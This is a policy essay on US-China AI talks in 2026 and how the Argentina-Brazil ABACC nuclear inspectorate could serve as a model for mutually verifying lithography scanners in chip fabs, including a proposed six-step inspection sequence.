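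On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed in New York that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places this dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, so the officials involved normally negotiate tariffs rather than inspections.

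Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi approved the alert channel and a continuing AI dialogue. They also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing the dialogue as about "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government describing it as about "AI". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had yet publicly said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

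The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Inspectors could hardly check such a promise, because it concerns what officers would do in a crisis. A list of scanners would be less ambitious, but inspectors could check it by counting the machines.

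Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the announced topics, this is the closest to verification, though sharing a test is very different from letting a rival run it. There seems to be no public confirmation that the separate AI dialogue due in November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, before a trade truce is due to expire on 10 January.

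### ABACC's three conditions

Two of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that three conditions had made their agency possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and willingness to accept an inspectorate's strict rules. The United States and China have partly compatible technical systems but only a little political and military confidence, and there is no sign that they are willing to accept such rules for chips.

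Argentina and Brazil enriched uranium by different methods, but both knew the IAEA's accounting rules. US and Chinese fabs use many of the same ASML scanners, but the two governments have no common rules for declaring them. A lack of common rules is probably easier to fix than a difference in equipment, since engineers can write rules faster than a country can replace its machines. Agreeing on rules will get harder as China installs scanners made by its own companies.

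Confidence between the United States and China exists mainly between their leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that while the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An inspection system would have to last beyond both men's time in office. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the ABACC directors, told Dunlap that trust in South America began among engineers and technicians and later reached the politicians. American and Chinese engineers have fewer chances to build such trust. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and the laboratory exchanges between the two countries' weapons scientists ended after the Cox Report. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among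 the obstacles even to the alert channel.

Few countries are willing to accept inspectors. The directors pointed out that many countries are happier to join a nuclear-weapon-free zone than a strict inspectorate. Such zones have 114 members, compared with ABACC's two. Dunlap doubts that the ABACC model would work where only one of two rivals has nuclear weapons, but wonders whether it might suit India and Pakistan, which both have them. By the same reasoning, DUV scanners are a better starting point than EUV scanners, because both sides have DUV.

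### Inspections that already happen

China and the United States both admit foreign inspectors for some purposes. China's most striking concession came in August 2022, when it agreed to admit inspectors from the PCAOB, the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies, after keeping them out for more than a decade. A law passed by Congress in 2020 had threatened to expel about 200 Chinese companies from American stock exchanges unless China let the inspectors in. After the agreement, more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms, and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

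The inspectors chose the files themselves, but they could view some of the sensitive material without being allowed to take it away. China's securities regulator said that its officials would pass on the documents and take part in interviews. Two weeks before the deal, PetroChina and four other state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, so the inspectors could not examine their later audits. A government could similarly shield scanners from inspection by declaring its most sensitive fabs military just before it signed an agreement.

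American export officials also visit Chinese companies to check that they are using licensed goods as promised. These visits are perhaps the closest existing parallel to scanner inspection, because an official goes to a particular factory to look at a particular machine. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own staff, so the buyer always has warning. Since October 2022, Washington has threatened to restrict sales to a buyer whose government delays a check for more than 60 days. The threat seems to have worked, since about 25 Chinese firms came off an American watch list that December after successful checks. But the visits exist to enforce export controls, and China would want a scanner agreement to forbid using inspection data for that purpose.

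International inspectors work in both countries under tight limits. The IAEA inspects only a handful of the civil nuclear plants that the two governments have volunteered. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit declared chemical plants in both countries, but American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. If the United States wanted exceptions like these for its fabs, China would surely ask for the same.

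None of these arrangements sends Chinese officials into an American factory on China's behalf, so the American half of a mutual inspection may face more domestic opposition than the Chinese half. The audit and export checks suggest that China allows inspections when its companies would otherwise lose money. The United States might therefore need to offer a small reward for a first scanner inspection, such as letting ASML service the machines at whichever fab China opened to inspectors.

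### Is a binding agreement out of reach?

A verification treaty is probably out of reach for now. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to AI chips, and Congress is close to tightening the rules on lithography scanners. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argues that the two governments first need a habit of talking.

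That view is about the present, and governments can change their positions, as Brazil did between 1985 and 1990. It did so partly because its technicians had done the preparation while the government was still saying no.

American, European and Chinese researchers have started on comparable work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a dozen authors from China and the West, examines how to turn goals for governing AI into claims that somebody could check. For instance, somebody could check whether a particular scanner is in bay four of a particular fab, but a promise not to misuse advanced lithography is too vague to check. The paper discusses three complementary approaches (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification) and argues that both countries should be able to trust the research on these tools.

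Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing and contact with governments and industry. Their paper covers AI systems in general, and they do not speak for either government. Still, a text that experts from both countries can sign is a better start than two official statements that call the same dialogue by different names.

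### A possible sequence

The six steps below extend the experience of Argentina and Brazil to scanners. No government or published proposal has put them forward.

| Step | What it would reveal | What would justify the next step | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange definitions | What each side wants to count | Both sides classify most test cases alike | Withdraw the document |
| Experts visit one older fab in each country | The layout and routines of an old plant | Both visits go as agreed | Stop issuing invitations |
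| Test counters together at a neutral site | How accurate they are and how to fool them | Error rates below an agreed limit | Take the equipment home |
| Declare scanners at a few sites | Models, serial numbers and locations there | The lists match what the other side already knows | Stop updating the lists |
| One pilot inspection each | Whether one list is accurate | The count matches, or the host explains the gap in time | Refuse a second visit |
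| Regular inspections | Whether the lists stay accurate | A good record, if the two sides want a cap | Leave on six months' notice |

The last column is a little optimistic, because a government can stop cooperating at any point but cannot take back what the other side has already learned, such as a serial number or a weakness in a counter. This is a good reason to put the least sensitive steps first.

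The next AI dialogue could start with definitions. Greer excluded export controls, but agreeing on what counts as an installed scanner would not change any control. Each side could write its own definitions and apply them to the same 20 invented cases, such as a DUV machine still in its crates or a retired EUV machine without its light source. Negotiators could then focus on the cases where the two sides' answers differed.

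**A visit to an older fab.** Each country could admit four of the other's engineers, in the same month, to a plant that makes car chips and has no immersion scanners. Trump and Xi could go themselves, as the Argentine and Brazilian presidents did at Pilcaniyeu and Aramar, but engineers would understand more of what they saw. The most useful result would be a list of everything that went wrong, such as a late visa or an uncovered label. Given what happened to the laboratory exchanges, American organisers should brief leaders of both parties in Congress before the Chinese engineers arrive.

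The United States and China could hold a joint measurement trial. Singapore would be a reasonable host because it has working fabs and good relations with both countries. The hosts could run an old scanner, count its wafer passes themselves, and compare their count with the readings from American and Chinese counters. Each team would then get a month to try to cheat the other's device.

The teams could also test a yes-or-no wafer reader without knowing which wafers were which. Suppose the reader made no mistakes on 300 permitted wafers. If its true rate of false alarms were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean run would be

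0.99³⁰⁰ = 5 per cent,

so both sides could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. They would need another 300 forbidden wafers to find out how often it missed a violation. A good result would not prove that the reader worked in a fab whose owner had years to study it.

An American and a Chinese laboratory could sign a modest legal agreement without creating an inspectorate. One model is ABACC's 2006 agreement with a South Korean safeguards institute, which Dunlap describes. It covers technical information and short staff visits, and renews every two years.

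**Sample declarations.** If a country could choose which sites to declare, it would choose its tidiest ones. To avoid this, each side could write a full register, put each site's entry in its own envelope, and lock all the envelopes in a safe that carried both countries' seals. The other side would then pick three envelopes to open. The rest would stay closed, and the seals would prevent anyone from changing them unnoticed.

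Each side could also ask about machines it already knew of. Suppose Washington knew the location of 50 Chinese scanners from delivery records, and five of them were missing from the register. If Washington asked about ten of the 50, chosen at random, it would have a 69 per cent chance of naming at least one of the missing machines. Each question would show Beijing what Washington knew, so the Americans would probably ask only about machines they had learned of from commercial records.

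**Each country could carry out one pilot inspection.** Two inspectors would visit one declared site, count the scanners and compare the serial numbers, with no access to wafers or production records. This would test the procedure much more than the other side's honesty. If nine of 90 Chinese entries were false, a visit to one randomly chosen site would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding a false entry. A clean result should therefore justify only more visits.

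**Regular inspections** would need new laws to protect inspectors and hosts, so an informal understanding could take the two countries only as far as the pilots. Argentina and Brazil took about four years to go from their scientists' first visits to exchanging lists. If American and Chinese engineers first visited each other's fabs in 2027 and moved at the same speed, their governments would exchange lists around 2031. By then China might have its own commercial immersion scanners, and fabs would have printed several more generations of AI chips.

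### Could the gestures be a trick?

A friendly visit can mislead the visitors. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress tour an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington said broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The visitors concluded that it was not a violation at that stage, but two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Brazil likewise declared in 1985 that its nuclear programme was peaceful while it was still hiding its enrichment work, though its claim of peaceful intent turned out to be true.

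A country can also gain more by prolonging the talks than by cheating. If Washington held back new export controls to protect the talks, Chinese fabs could use the time to stockpile DUV machines, as they did before the Dutch controls of 2024. China could likewise object that ASML would keep delivering EUV scanners to America's allies during the talks.

The two sides could limit this by not trading valuable concessions for gestures. They should exchange a tour of one old fab for a tour of another, but permission to service scanners should wait until a pilot inspection has produced an accurate count. Both governments should keep using their own intelligence, and neither should tell its public that a visit to one plant is evidence about the others.

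Deadlines would help too, but they carry a risk. Brazil would have missed almost any deadline for accepting inspectors that Argentina had set in 1985, and the talks that eventually produced ABACC might have ended. Deadlines for small pieces of work would be safer, such as 60 days to return the 20 test cases. A government that was only stalling would then have to miss a series of easy deadlines, and the other side would notice long before anyone had opened a modern fab to inspectors.
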